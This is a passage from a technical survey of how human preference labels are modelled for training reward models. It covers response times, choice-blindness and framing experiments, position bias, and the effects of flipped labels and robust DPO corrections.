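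When decisions of every speed are counted, the condition requires A to win at least half of them. For a single pair, response times can therefore confirm the majority choice or leave the preference undetermined, but they cannot reverse the majority choice. The preference between the gamble and the sure payment stays undetermined because the gamble leads among the fastest decisions and the sure payment leads overall. The analyst avoids a wrong conclusion but doesn't learn which option is better. When the noise is symmetric, or the person follows a drift-diffusion process, the condition always holds for the better option, so an analyst with enough data can still identify it.

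If noise is symmetric, the analyst can also use response times to compare the strengths of preferences. The right measure is the (1 − p)/p percentile of the response times, where p is the choice frequency, rather than the mean or median. Suppose a response C beats A 75% of the time and D 80% of the time. The analyst then compares the 33rd percentile of the times for choosing C over A with the 25th percentile of the times for choosing C over D. If these are 12 and 8 seconds, the shorter time means that C's lead over D is larger, so A is better than D even if nobody has compared them.

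The assumption that people choose faster when their preference is stronger has support from other kinds of choice. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite Dashiell's 1937 work on favourite colours and later studies of decisions about risk and delayed rewards. However, they show that their model can fit any pattern of choices and response times on a single pair, so testing it requires data on several pairs. They also note that researchers would have to separate the time spent deciding from the time spent taking in information. Estimating whole distributions of response times requires many judgements per pair, which most preference datasets lack.

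The same mathematics applies if each judgement comes from a different person with fixed tastes. A then counts as better if its average utility across people is higher, as long as the relationship between preference strength and response speed does not differ systematically between people who prefer A and people who prefer B. If most annotators mildly prefer A and a minority strongly prefer B, a developer could see from the quick choices of B that A might not have the higher average reward.

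### Learning from one judgement per pair

Sawarni and colleagues avoid the need for repeats by training a network to predict the average time for each pair. If Y is +1 when the annotator picks A and −1 when she picks B, T is the time she took and t is the predicted average, the obvious loss is (Y − r·t)², where r is the reward gap to be learned. Any error in t then distorts r. Their loss adds a correction that uses a rough first estimate of the gap, r₀, which can come from an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit:

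(Y − (T − t)·r₀ − r·t)².

If the predicted time t is too high by e, the correction adds e·r₀ inside the bracket and the last term subtracts e·r. These nearly cancel when r₀ is close to r, so moderate errors in t have little effect.

The gain is greatest for lopsided pairs, where choices reveal almost nothing about the size of the gap. For a single pair with a = 1, their variance formulas imply these numbers of judgements for a standard error of 0.1:

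| Gap δ | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 130 |
| 2 | 1,400 | 210 |
| 5 | 550,000 | 500 |

The number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the reward gap when the analyst uses only choices, but roughly in proportion to the gap when she also uses response times. Response times could therefore remove much of the reason for bounding the relative reward gap |δ|/s. The finite-sample theorems still assume an absolute bound on the reward gap, but the error grows only polynomially with that bound.

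All of this depends on annotators behaving as the drift-diffusion model describes. Sawarni and colleagues tested the method on prompts and images from a public dataset, but simulated both the choices and the response times from an existing reward model's scores. Their method recovered those scores with less error than a Bradley-Terry fit. This is good evidence that the loss works when the drift-diffusion model is correct, but the experiment did not test whether the model is correct for people. They also assume that all annotators share one reward function, and treat the threshold and the reading time as known in the main analysis.

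*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies the same idea to new users. It aims for a model that can infer a person's rewards from a few of her past judgements without further training. The paper argues that choices alone cannot make this work for every possible user, and that adding response times removes the obstacle. If rewards are linear in some features, the ratio of average choice to average response time is also linear in those features, while the choice probability is not. The paper sets the thresholds at ±½ for every type of person, which makes s equal to 1 and again rules out differences in caution.

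### Ranking comparisons by strength

Kaufmann and colleagues make the weaker assumption that, within a group of similar comparisons called a stratum, a shorter response time indicates a stronger preference. The relationship need not follow any formula or hold across strata. A stratum might contain one annotator's judgements of texts of similar length. Differences in reading speed between annotators then have no effect, because the method never compares their times.

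ResponseRank sorts the comparisons in each stratum from strongest to weakest and adds a dummy item with a fixed score of 0 at the bottom. The score of a comparison is the predicted reward gap between the chosen and the rejected response. Training maximizes the probability of the sorted order under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. Plackett-Luce fills the ranking from the top, and each remaining item takes the next place with probability proportional to e^score.

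Take two comparisons with predicted gaps of 1.5 and 0.5. If the annotator decided the first one faster, the observed order has probability

e^1.5/(e^1.5 + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5/(e^0.5 + 1) = 0.39.

If she decided the second comparison faster, the probability is 0.19, and training will push the two predicted gaps towards the opposite order. A Bradley-Terry loss gives 0.51 in both cases because it ignores response times. The dummy item makes the loss depend on which option she preferred, since a comparison with a negative predicted gap would rank below it. With only one comparison in the stratum, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

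The method still uses a fixed noise scale, because Plackett-Luce treats the ordering of strengths as being as noisy as the choices, whether that ordering comes from careful ratings or unreliable response times. Small strata limit the error from a poor signal but do not eliminate it.

In simulations with 50 training comparisons, Kaufmann and colleagues gave five groups of annotators very different speeds. They measured the correlation between the true and learned sizes of reward gaps, where 0 means that a model learned nothing about size and 1 is perfect:

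| Simulated data | Bradley-Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank, all groups pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise in choices or times | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Bradley-Terry choices, noisy times | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Drift-diffusion choices and times | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

Using pooled response times gave worse results than ignoring them, which supports comparing them only locally. ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's results with 61% to 83% as much data. It also predicted more choices correctly, but under the drift-diffusion model, the most realistic of the three, accuracy rose only from 76.3% to 77.7%.

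The researchers then trained reward models on MultiPref, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and one of the four available labels for each pair. They repeated the training with 30 random splits of the data and tested the results on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models:

| Strength signal | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
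| Response time | 47.2 |
| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2 |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6 |

In the only test here with real annotators and real response times, the times did no better than a random order, even among responses from the same annotator to texts of similar length. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the recorded times were too crude because they included time spent rating several separate qualities and writing justifications. This is plausible, so the result does not rule out that times from a simpler interface would be useful.

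Using stated strength raised the score by 0.6 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.41). A third of the comparisons could not be paired with one that the same annotator had graded differently, so the method could not use their grades. On held-out MultiPref pairs, stated strength scored 73.9%, compared with 74.2% for Bradley-Terry after two passes through the data and 70.9% after three. The two grades therefore added little information beyond the choices in this dataset.

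Agreement produced a clear gain of 3.0 points, but it combines the choices of four people, counting a "slight" preference as half a "clear" one, so it does not directly measure the strength of one person's preference. Kaufmann and colleagues report that this version matched the Bradley-Terry model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. But because each pair required four annotations, it used about 2.8 times as many judgements. A fairer test would give the Bradley-Terry model all four labels for each pair, or the same total number of judgements spread over new pairs.

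## Experiments that change how the question is asked

Researchers collect grades, response times and choices by showing annotators a particular question on a particular screen. If a judgement is a fixed reward gap plus random noise, changing the wording, the order of the responses or the annotators' training should not shift choices in a predictable direction. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to different versions of the same question.

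### What a change in noise can do

A new version of the question may still change the noise scale s. With δ fixed, a different s can only move the probability of choosing A towards or away from one half. If A wins 73% of the time with one wording and 62% with another, the second wording may simply have doubled the noise. If A's share falls from 73% to 40%, noise alone cannot explain the change. (Pooled labels allow an exception. If 55% of people always choose A and 45% always choose B, a layout that makes a fifth of the first group pick the wrong response cuts A's share to 44%.)

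Survey researchers have known for decades that wording changes answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) gives the example of asking whether the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television, and notes that opinion questions are more sensitive to such changes than factual questions. People's preferences between bets also reverse in a consistent direction when they price the bets instead of choosing between them.

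### Swapping the response after the choice

Choice blindness is a more dramatic effect. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of 15 trials, the researchers used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment ended. Some people justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

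*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted this experiment to preference labelling. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of short chatbot responses from Anthropic's public preference dataset. After ten of the choices, a new page showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Four of these ten pages showed the response the participant had rejected. None of the pages had an A or B label or showed the other response.

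Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected (95% interval 86% to 94%). Eleven people made all 18 detections. If detections were independent, with a 9% chance for each swap, about 16 people would have noticed at least one. Some participants were therefore probably more alert than others, which makes the true interval a little wider. Nine more people described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, although they had not objected to any swap during the task.

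Language models, with manual checks, sorted the 200 justifications by which response they fitted:

| Justification | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Points out the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Fits the response the participant chose | 69 | 34.5% |
| Fits the swapped-in response | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. She was then shown the rejected response in its place, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and praised it for "specific and accurate information". Participants did this in less than a quarter of the undetected swaps. They more often gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests that they remembered something about it. Some may also have noticed the swap without saying so, since complaining about the quality of the displayed response did not count as detection. *Restoring sight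 in choice blindness* presents evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people detect some swaps without reporting them.

Wu argues that it makes no difference to a developer whether annotators notice a swap if they say nothing, because annotation platforms record only the label, and a corrupted label stays in place when no one objects. However, participants in the experiment made their choices before the swap. An ordinary platform would have recorded those original choices and would not have swapped the responses afterwards.

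Annotators can also miss a swap when their choices are stable. An annotator who always prefers the more accurate response, but forgets which text she picked as soon as the page changes, would miss every swap and still give the same answer each time she saw the pair. If another annotator chose by coin toss and remembered the result perfectly, she would catch every swap but repeat her choice only half the time. The 91% therefore reflects weak memory, weak attachment to the choice, or trust in the page, and is not an estimate of repeat agreement.

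Memory may not fully explain choice blindness. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* argues against that account. There is also evidence that a swap can change what people want. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, cite studies in which people liked the swapped-in option more within seconds of the choice. This challenges the idea of fixed rewards, but the change followed a deception, and annotators' preferences might still be stable without one. A direct test would show participants the same pairs again a week later and compare repeat agreement for swapped and unswapped trials. Wu leaves test-retest stability to future work.

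The same experiment also found that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. This finding is less prominent but more directly relevant to label noise. If participants and the original annotators all had the same chance of picking the better response in every pair, that chance would be about 67%. Differences in taste could produce the same agreement rate, so this result does not establish the noise scale either.

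### Teaching people how to choose

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) changed the conditions before people chose. They used a simple game in which a vehicle moves around a grid, so that they could teach participants the true reward for every event and calculate which path was better. Each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the destination adds 50.

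Even with known rewards, people can compare two unfinished paths in more than one way. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from its destination. One path goes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins, for a score of −1. The other goes three moves towards it and scores −3. The first path has the higher "partial return", the sum of rewards so far. But it leaves the vehicle eight moves away, with a best possible final score of 41, compared with 45 for the second path. The second path therefore has less "regret", which means it gives up less of the score the player could have achieved. An algorithm built on the assumption that people choose by partial return will draw the wrong conclusions from the choices of someone who chooses by regret.

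Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards each rule in three ways:

- They displayed the partial return or the regret beside each path, without telling people to use it. About 40 people took part in each of three groups, including a control group that saw neither number.
- They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and practise choosing by it, with feedback. Each group had ten people. In a further experiment, people learned the rule in the delivery game and then judged paths in a space game with different rewards.
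- They changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group had nine people.

For the displays and the training, they report how often choices matched the intended rule:

| Intervention | Rule | Control group | After intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
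| Numbers displayed | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |

Rewording the question had smaller effects. Asking about immediate outcomes moved choices significantly towards partial return, but asking about decision-making had no clear effect. In a version of the game with random teleportation, neither of two rewordings had a significant effect in the intended direction, and one moved choices towards a rule the researchers were not aiming for. The results for wording are weak because the statistical tests treat the several hundred choices in each condition as independent, although only nine or ten people made them.

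The trained groups also answered a different question from the control group. After learning about partial return, for example, people had to say which path had "the highest score so far". The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of the new question, and some of the shift is people following instructions. Not everyone agreed with the rule they were taught. On a seven-point scale from "always disagreed" to "always agreed", people trained in partial return rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 on average, while those trained in regret rated theirs at 6.3.

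Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that the interventions may instead have taught people more about the true rewards. They expect this effect to be small, because participants had to pass a comprehension test and because better understanding alone should improve the fit to both rules. Training in partial return improved the fit to partial return but made the fit to regret worse than in the control group. Better knowledge or less noise would not easily produce that pattern. Training in regret, however, improved the fit to both rules, so part of its effect could come from better understanding or more careful choice.

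The displays provide the strongest evidence that choices can shift while the rewards stay fixed. It is less clear how far the result applies to language models, because most RLHF compares single responses, for which the rules in these experiments largely coincide. The closest equivalent to these experiments would be to ask one group of annotators which response is more useful now and another group which would help the user more in the long run. However, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people overrode their own judgement because they believed their answers would train a system. In a small survey that was not a controlled experiment, Ghafouri and colleagues found that about 13% of annotators gave inconsistent scores to prompts that differed only slightly in wording.

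### Scores and choices from the same people

Developers can also ask annotators to score each response separately instead of choosing between two. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, compared these formats on 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, half of them about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Thirty-three graduate students rated single responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the same responses in pairs. Two students judged each pair in both formats. The researchers turned the ratings into choices by comparing the two scores, so the possible answers were A, B or no preference:

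| Comparison | Same answer | Weighted κ |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, both choosing in pairs | 59% | 0.40 |
| Two people, both rating singly | 54% | 0.38 |
| One person, rating and choosing | 60% | 0.50 |

Pairwise choices were not clearly more reliable than ratings. Changing the format made students disagree with themselves nearly as often as with each other. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things. They also found that the pairs with the largest disagreements mostly differed between the two formats.

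Both findings could be due to noise, because the study did not ask students to repeat a judgement in the same format. If students who made the same pairwise choice twice would also give the same answer only 60% of the time, the change of format would have had no effect. With only two annotators per pair, large disagreements are also partly due to chance, and a second round of pairwise choices might well have produced a different list.

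Averaged data suggest that the formats largely agree. The correlation between the students' two sets of strength scores was 0.55. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found a correlation of 0.90 between preferences and differences in helpfulness scores in a dataset with several annotators per pair. If both formats measured the same thing, averaging five judgements in each would raise a correlation of 0.55 to 0.86. The comparison is rough because the two datasets had different annotators and texts, but the results are consistent with both formats measuring the same quantity with a lot of noise. Choices did pick up finer distinctions than scores, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

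One format can still suit some uses better than another. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged the same paintings by rating them and by choosing between pairs, and choices gave higher agreement on all four measures. One likely reason is that a generous expert scores every painting higher, which doesn't affect her choice between two of them. But the comparison also favours choices, because each expert's ranking from choices combined many pairwise judgements, while the ranking from ratings used a five-point scale that leaves many of the 50 paintings tied.

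### Order and layout

A preference for one position is easy to detect when the options are identical. Wu describes an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Under a logistic model, this gives the rightmost pair a utility advantage over the leftmost of about 1.4 times the noise scale.

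People comparing chatbot responses seem to have much less position bias. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) used data with responses in random order, and humans chose the second response almost exactly half the time. All three language models that judged the same responses favoured the second one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time, so a bias of that size was detectable in the data.

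Even when the overall split is even, some people may favour the first response and others the second. Showing a pair again in the opposite order tests for this, because an annotator who always picks the first response will change her verdict. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual responses, did this for 10% of its comparisons, and human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. That is well above the 68% in the three-day test on chatbot responses, perhaps because the pairs were easier or because people remembered them.

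Unless the order of responses is randomised, position bias is hard to distinguish from a difference in quality. Annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* favoured the second response by 5.1 percentage points, but stronger models may have written more of the second responses. If position caused all of the difference, its effect on an evenly matched pair would be only about a tenth of a noise scale. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, the first response received 43% of choices and the second 37%. But students had also rated the first responses higher when they saw each response alone, so quality probably explains the difference.

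Good evidence about layout is scarcer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, calls the design of these interfaces "more of an art than a science". Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, gave six trained annotators a new screen on which they could highlight matching words in an article and its summaries. Average agreement between annotators fell from κ = 0.59 to 0.46. However, the annotators had used the old screen for six months, and on the new one they also had to rank the best summaries instead of picking one. Agreement recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 items, so unfamiliarity probably explains part of the drop. All six said highlighting was useful, though one never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that employees may feel obliged to praise a new tool.

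Lower agreement could reflect a larger s. Beck and colleagues' hate speech study, which *Annotation Sensitivity* summarises, is clearer evidence that layout can shift answers in one direction. Annotators marked 40.0% of tweets as offensive when they answered two questions about a tweet on one screen, compared with 33.8% under one particular ordering of the questions. These were yes-or-no labels rather than preferences. Collecting more of them with the same screen would not remove the difference.

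### Errors that more labels do not remove

Suppose the wording or layout adds the same shift b in favour of A to every annotator's judgement. The probability of choosing A becomes σ((δ + b)/s). If B is better by 0.2 and the shift towards A is 0.3, the share of wrong labels depends on the noise scale as follows:

| Noise scale s | Wrong labels, no shift | Wrong labels, shift of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
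| 1 | 45% | 52.5% |
| 0.2 | 27% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 73% |

More consistent annotators make fewer mistakes without the shift but more with it, because they follow the shifted comparison more reliably. The flip rate exceeds one half in every row, so a bound on the noise scale no longer guarantees that the better response wins most of the time. Collecting more labels makes the majority vote less accurate. At s = 1, a majority vote of 101 annotators picks the better response about 31% of the time, and a vote of 10,001 almost never does.

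A larger noise scale s can account for variation that has no common direction, such as lapses of attention, changes of mood and fixed quirks that differ between people. If some annotators favour the left-hand response and others the right-hand one equally strongly, their pooled labels look much like those of slightly noisier annotators with no bias. But a larger s cannot represent a shift that many annotators share, such as the effect of rewording the reactor request in PluriHarms.

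Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept that an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for it, which a developer can reasonably train on. They object to treating the variation as preference when it depends on something the model should not learn, such as presentation order. For example, an annotator who always picks whichever option comes first will also choose A 75% of the time if A comes first in 75% of her comparisons.

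If a developer knows what causes a shift in judgements and varies it, a model can estimate the shift separately. *DIAL* (2026) notes that the Bradley-Terry model can include display order as an extra variable. Randomising the order removes most of the error without changing the model. If A is better by 0.5 and the first position adds 0.3, A wins 69% of the time when it comes first and 55% when it comes second. The average, 62%, implies a gap of 0.49. If A always came first, the estimated gap would approach 0.8 as the developer collected more labels.

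Wording effects are harder to correct by averaging than order effects. Neither response deserves an advantage for its position, so averaging over both orders gives a sensible answer. But "better immediate outcomes" and "better decision-making" are different criteria, and averaging the answers mixes the two. Before collecting the labels, the developer has to decide which criterion to train the reward model on.

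## What happens to trained models when labels are corrupted

Even with careful wording and random order, some labels in a preference dataset will be wrong. To measure the damage, researchers take an existing dataset, reverse a known share of its labels, train a model on the result and compare it with a model trained on the original labels. This comparison measures only the effect of the added errors, because the original "clean" labels already contain noise.

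### What random flipping removes

Suppose annotators would choose A over B with probability p, and the experimenter then reverses each label with probability e. The record shows a win for A if annotators chose A and the label survived, or if they chose B and the label flipped:

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). As long as e is below one half, the favourite stays the favourite and the order of the choice probabilities does not change, but every lead shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. With e = 0.3 and p = 0.9, q is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. The table shows the reward gaps that a Bradley-Terry model with s = 1 would infer:

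| Better response wins, no flips | Inferred gap | Wins with 30% flips | Inferred gap | Share of gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 52% | 0.08 | 40% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 66% | 0.66 | 30% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 69.6% | 0.83 | 18% |

Flipping labels shrinks large gaps the most, whereas a larger noise scale would divide all gaps by the same number. If a fraction e of labels is flipped, no response can win more than 1 − e of its recorded comparisons, so the largest possible gap is ln((1 − e)/e). This is 0.85 at 30% flips and 4.6 at 1%. Even a low rate of careless errors is therefore enough to bound |δ|/s in the recorded labels, however strong the annotators' preferences are.

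More labels can make up for random flips. When two options are nearly tied, measuring the lead as precisely as with unflipped labels takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, where e is the fraction flipped. That is roughly 6 times as many at 30% flips and 25 times as many at 40%.

### Margins fall before accuracy does

Wu, who ran the choice-blindness experiment with crowdworkers, also trained reward models of two sizes (86 million and 2 billion parameters) on Anthropic's public preference dataset after reversing 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of its 160,800 training labels. Wu tested the models on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels and measured accuracy (the share of pairs in which the model scored the chosen response higher) and reward margin (the average score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one).

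According to curves fitted to the results, the margin fell to half its original size when 16.3% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. The smaller model's accuracy dropped by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. With 50% flipped, it dropped by 17.4 points and was no better than chance.

Wu calls the small change in accuracy a danger because a developer who monitors accuracy would not notice the corruption. But accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and random flipping preserves that order. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, accuracy would not drop at all until e reached one half, so the lost points reflect a limited number of labels. More individual verdicts changed than the drop in accuracy suggests. At 10% flips, the corrupted model disagreed with the clean one on 11.3% of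 test pairs, with about 6.1% going from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Retraining on clean labels with a different random seed would also change some verdicts.

The halving points are harder to interpret. A model that matched the recorded frequencies exactly would lose half its margin at 25% flips if every pair were a near-tie, and at a lower flip rate if some pairs were clear. The smaller model fits this pattern but the larger one does not, so the larger model's margin must also depend on how it learned in its single pass through the data. Wu suggests that greater capacity makes a model more robust, but the two models also differ in architecture and learning rate, so their halving points are weak evidence for that.

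Wu used best-of-N selection to test whether corruption affects the responses users would read. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, each reward model selected the response it scored highest from up to 64 of them, and the clean reward model scored the selections. The clean model's selections scored 0.335 points higher than a random response. This improvement shrank as the flip rate rose and vanished at 50%.

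The result at 50% was inevitable, because labels reversed half the time contain no information about quality. The decline at lower rates is more informative, because it shows that the corrupted models misordered some responses. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so smaller margins cannot explain the decline. However, the judge was the clean reward model rather than people, so the test measures agreement with that model, including any mistakes it makes. The selected responses' scores also rose with N under every corrupted model, even the one trained on 50% flips. This is not evidence of improvement, because the highest of 64 scores will exceed the highest of two on average whatever the scores measure.

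A model trained on uninformative labels doesn't necessarily score responses at random. When 50% of the labels were flipped, the rank correlation between a response's score and its length was 0.39.

### Flipping the closest pairs

Wu then reversed 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest reward margins or those with the smallest. Reversing the smallest-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing the largest-margin pairs left it largely intact. The smaller model disagreed with its clean-label counterpart on 40% of test pairs after the smallest-margin reversals and on 23% after the largest-margin ones.

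This is the opposite of what the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Suppose the better response wins 55% of the time in the closest 30% of pairs, 70% in the middle 40% and 95% in the clearest 30%. Then 73% of all labels favour the better response. Reversing every label on the closest pairs lowers this to 70%, because those labels were close to coin tosses anyway. Reversing the labels on the clearest pairs instead lowers it to 46%, so most labels are then wrong.

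So the pairs with the smallest margins were probably not close calls for the annotators. Wu does not specify which model supplied the margins, or whether a margin counted as small when the model scored the rejected response higher. If it did, the test would have reversed many labels that contradicted the model, which should have made the data more consistent with the model. A network may also give small margins to pairs it has not learned to judge, such as those decided by a factual error, even if nearly everyone agrees about them. Reversing those labels would remove the main source of information about that kind of quality.

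In the MultiPref data, small gaps between Bradley-Terry scores did not usefully predict which pairs divided annotators. This is an independent reason to doubt that a model's margin measures human uncertainty. Wu nevertheless treats small-margin pairs as the ones most exposed to choice blindness, citing a test in which language-model judges more readily accepted a false account of their choice when their preference was weak. That test counted a preference as weak if the judge had disagreed with the human label, which does not measure strength. A better experiment would collect labels from several people for each pair, sort the pairs by agreement, and then reverse the labels on those with the most or the least agreement.

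### Noise that the model already expects

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a more optimistic result. It examines how much a language model can improve as the number of comparisons M grows. Its theory models training as picking the best of many responses whose rewards follow a normal distribution. For large m, the best of m such responses is about √(2·ln m) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons can cover at most 2M responses, so the possible improvement grows roughly with √(log M). The improvement is also limited by how much the language model is allowed to change.

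The researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of annotators. It scored 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers arranged these responses into 300,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, used each one for best-of-N selection, and scored the selected responses with the large model. In one version of the training data, they always labeled the higher-scoring response as preferred. In the other, they drew each label from a Bradley-Terry model with s = 1, and 33.6% of the labels differed from those in the first version.

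The predicted trend held with noisy labels. A curve in √(log M) explained 95.1% of the variation in the best improvement achieved by the smallest model, compared with 99.2% with noiseless labels. A curve in log M fitted the noisy results slightly better, at 95.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant. These percentages measure how well the curves fit, so they do not show that noisy labels produced equally large improvements.

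How can a third of the labels change without breaking the trend, when 16% to 33% was enough to halve Wu's margins? The number of flips is similar, but they fall on different pairs. Bradley-Terry noise falls mostly on near-ties, and how often it reverses a pair is exactly what tells the model the size of the gap. Compare two pairs under Bradley-Terry noise and under a constant flip rate with the same average:

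| True gap | Labels reversed by Bradley-Terry noise | Inferred gap | Noiseless labels reversed at a constant rate | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 0.2 | 25% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 5% | 3 | 25% | 1.1 |

In the first case, a reward model with enough data recovers both gaps. In the second, it learns which responses are better but cannot distinguish the large gap from the small one. Wu's flips added to whatever noise the human labels already had, so they shrank the recorded gaps, whereas Aouad and colleagues added the one kind of noise that the training loss assumes.

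The amount of noise was realistic. Two simulated annotators labelling the same pairs would have agreed between 55% and 66% of the time, at or below the low end of the usual range for people. But the researchers tested only one noise scale, setting s to 1 in the units of the large model's scores. The guarantee in their theorem for noisy labels depends on the ratio of the noise scale to the spread of the rewards, and it can be very weak. If the two are equal, the bound on the loss from ranking errors drops below one standard deviation only when there are about 10³⁵ responses. For realistic numbers of responses, the experiment is therefore better evidence than the theorem. It shows that Bradley-Terry noise of this size does little harm to the trend, but not what other kinds of human error would do.

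### Correcting for a known flip rate

If a developer knew the flip rate, she could undo its effect on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, showed how to do this for direct preference optimization (DPO). Let g be the model's reward gap in favour of the response recorded as better, and let ℓ(g) = −log σ(g) be the ordinary loss. The corrected loss is

[(1 − e)·ℓ(g) − e·ℓ(−g)] / (1 − 2e).

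This can be checked for a pair whose true label gives a gap of g. With probability 1 − e, the label is intact and the loss is as written. With probability e, the label has flipped, and g and −g change places. When the two cases are averaged by probability, the ℓ(−g) terms cancel and the coefficients of ℓ(g) add up to ((1 − e)² − e²)/(1 − 2e) = 1. The expected loss on corrupted labels therefore equals the ordinary loss on clean ones.

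An older method called label smoothing, or conservative DPO, adds the term e·ℓ(−g), which the corrected loss subtracts, so the two methods change the gap in opposite directions. When flipping 30% of labels reduces a 90% preference to 66%, the ordinary loss leads to a gap of 0.66. The corrected loss restores the gap to 2.20, while label smoothing with e = 0.3 shrinks it further, to 0.26. Smoothing can stop a model from becoming overconfident, but it does not recover preference strength.

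Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction on film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They reversed 40% of the labels at random, so the errors exactly matched the noise model that the correction assumes, and trained GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019. After 1,000 steps, the model trained with the corrected loss reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as training on clean labels, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for label smoothing.

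The correction becomes unstable as the flip rate e approaches one half. The multipliers on the two terms are 1.75 and 0.75 at e = 0.3, but 25.5 and 24.5 at e = 0.49, so the loss becomes a small difference between two large numbers. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the estimation error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e), so matching the accuracy of clean labels takes 100 times as many labels at e = 0.45 and 2,500 times as many at e = 0.49. Their proof also assumes a limit on the size of the model's parameters, so it requires a bounded reward range as well as a flip rate below one half.

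An incorrect value of e causes problems much sooner. If q is the recorded win rate, the corrected loss uses (q − e)/(1 − 2e) as the clean win rate. For q = 0.66, setting e = 0.3 gives 0.90. Setting e = 0.35 gives 1.03, which is not a valid probability, and the loss then keeps falling as the gap grows to infinity. Setting e too low, at 0.2, gives 0.77, which only undercorrects.

A developer also cannot determine the flip rate e from the labels for a single pair. A win rate of 66% could mean a 90% preference with 30% flips, or a 66% preference with none. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the rate is known, and in practice choose it by cross-validation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which still teaches this correction, suggests that rates from 5% to 20% cover most real annotation noise.

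The flip rate cannot be estimated from repeat agreement, because that estimate also counts the ordinary wavering that the Bradley-Terry model already includes. If annotators pick the better response 80% of the time only because the gap is 1.39 noise scales, the estimated flip rate is 20%, but the correct value of e is zero. A developer who set e to 0.2 would conclude that the clean win rate was 100%, and the fitted gap would again grow without limit.

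### Flip rates that depend on the pair

Annotators probably misread long technical answers more often than short ones, in which case no single value of e is right. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate rate for each pair. Their flip rate is a logistic function of features such as the average length of the responses, the difference in length, how predictable the text is to the language model, and the model's current reward gap. If p is the model's probability for the recorded preference and e_x is the estimated flip rate for the pair, the loss is

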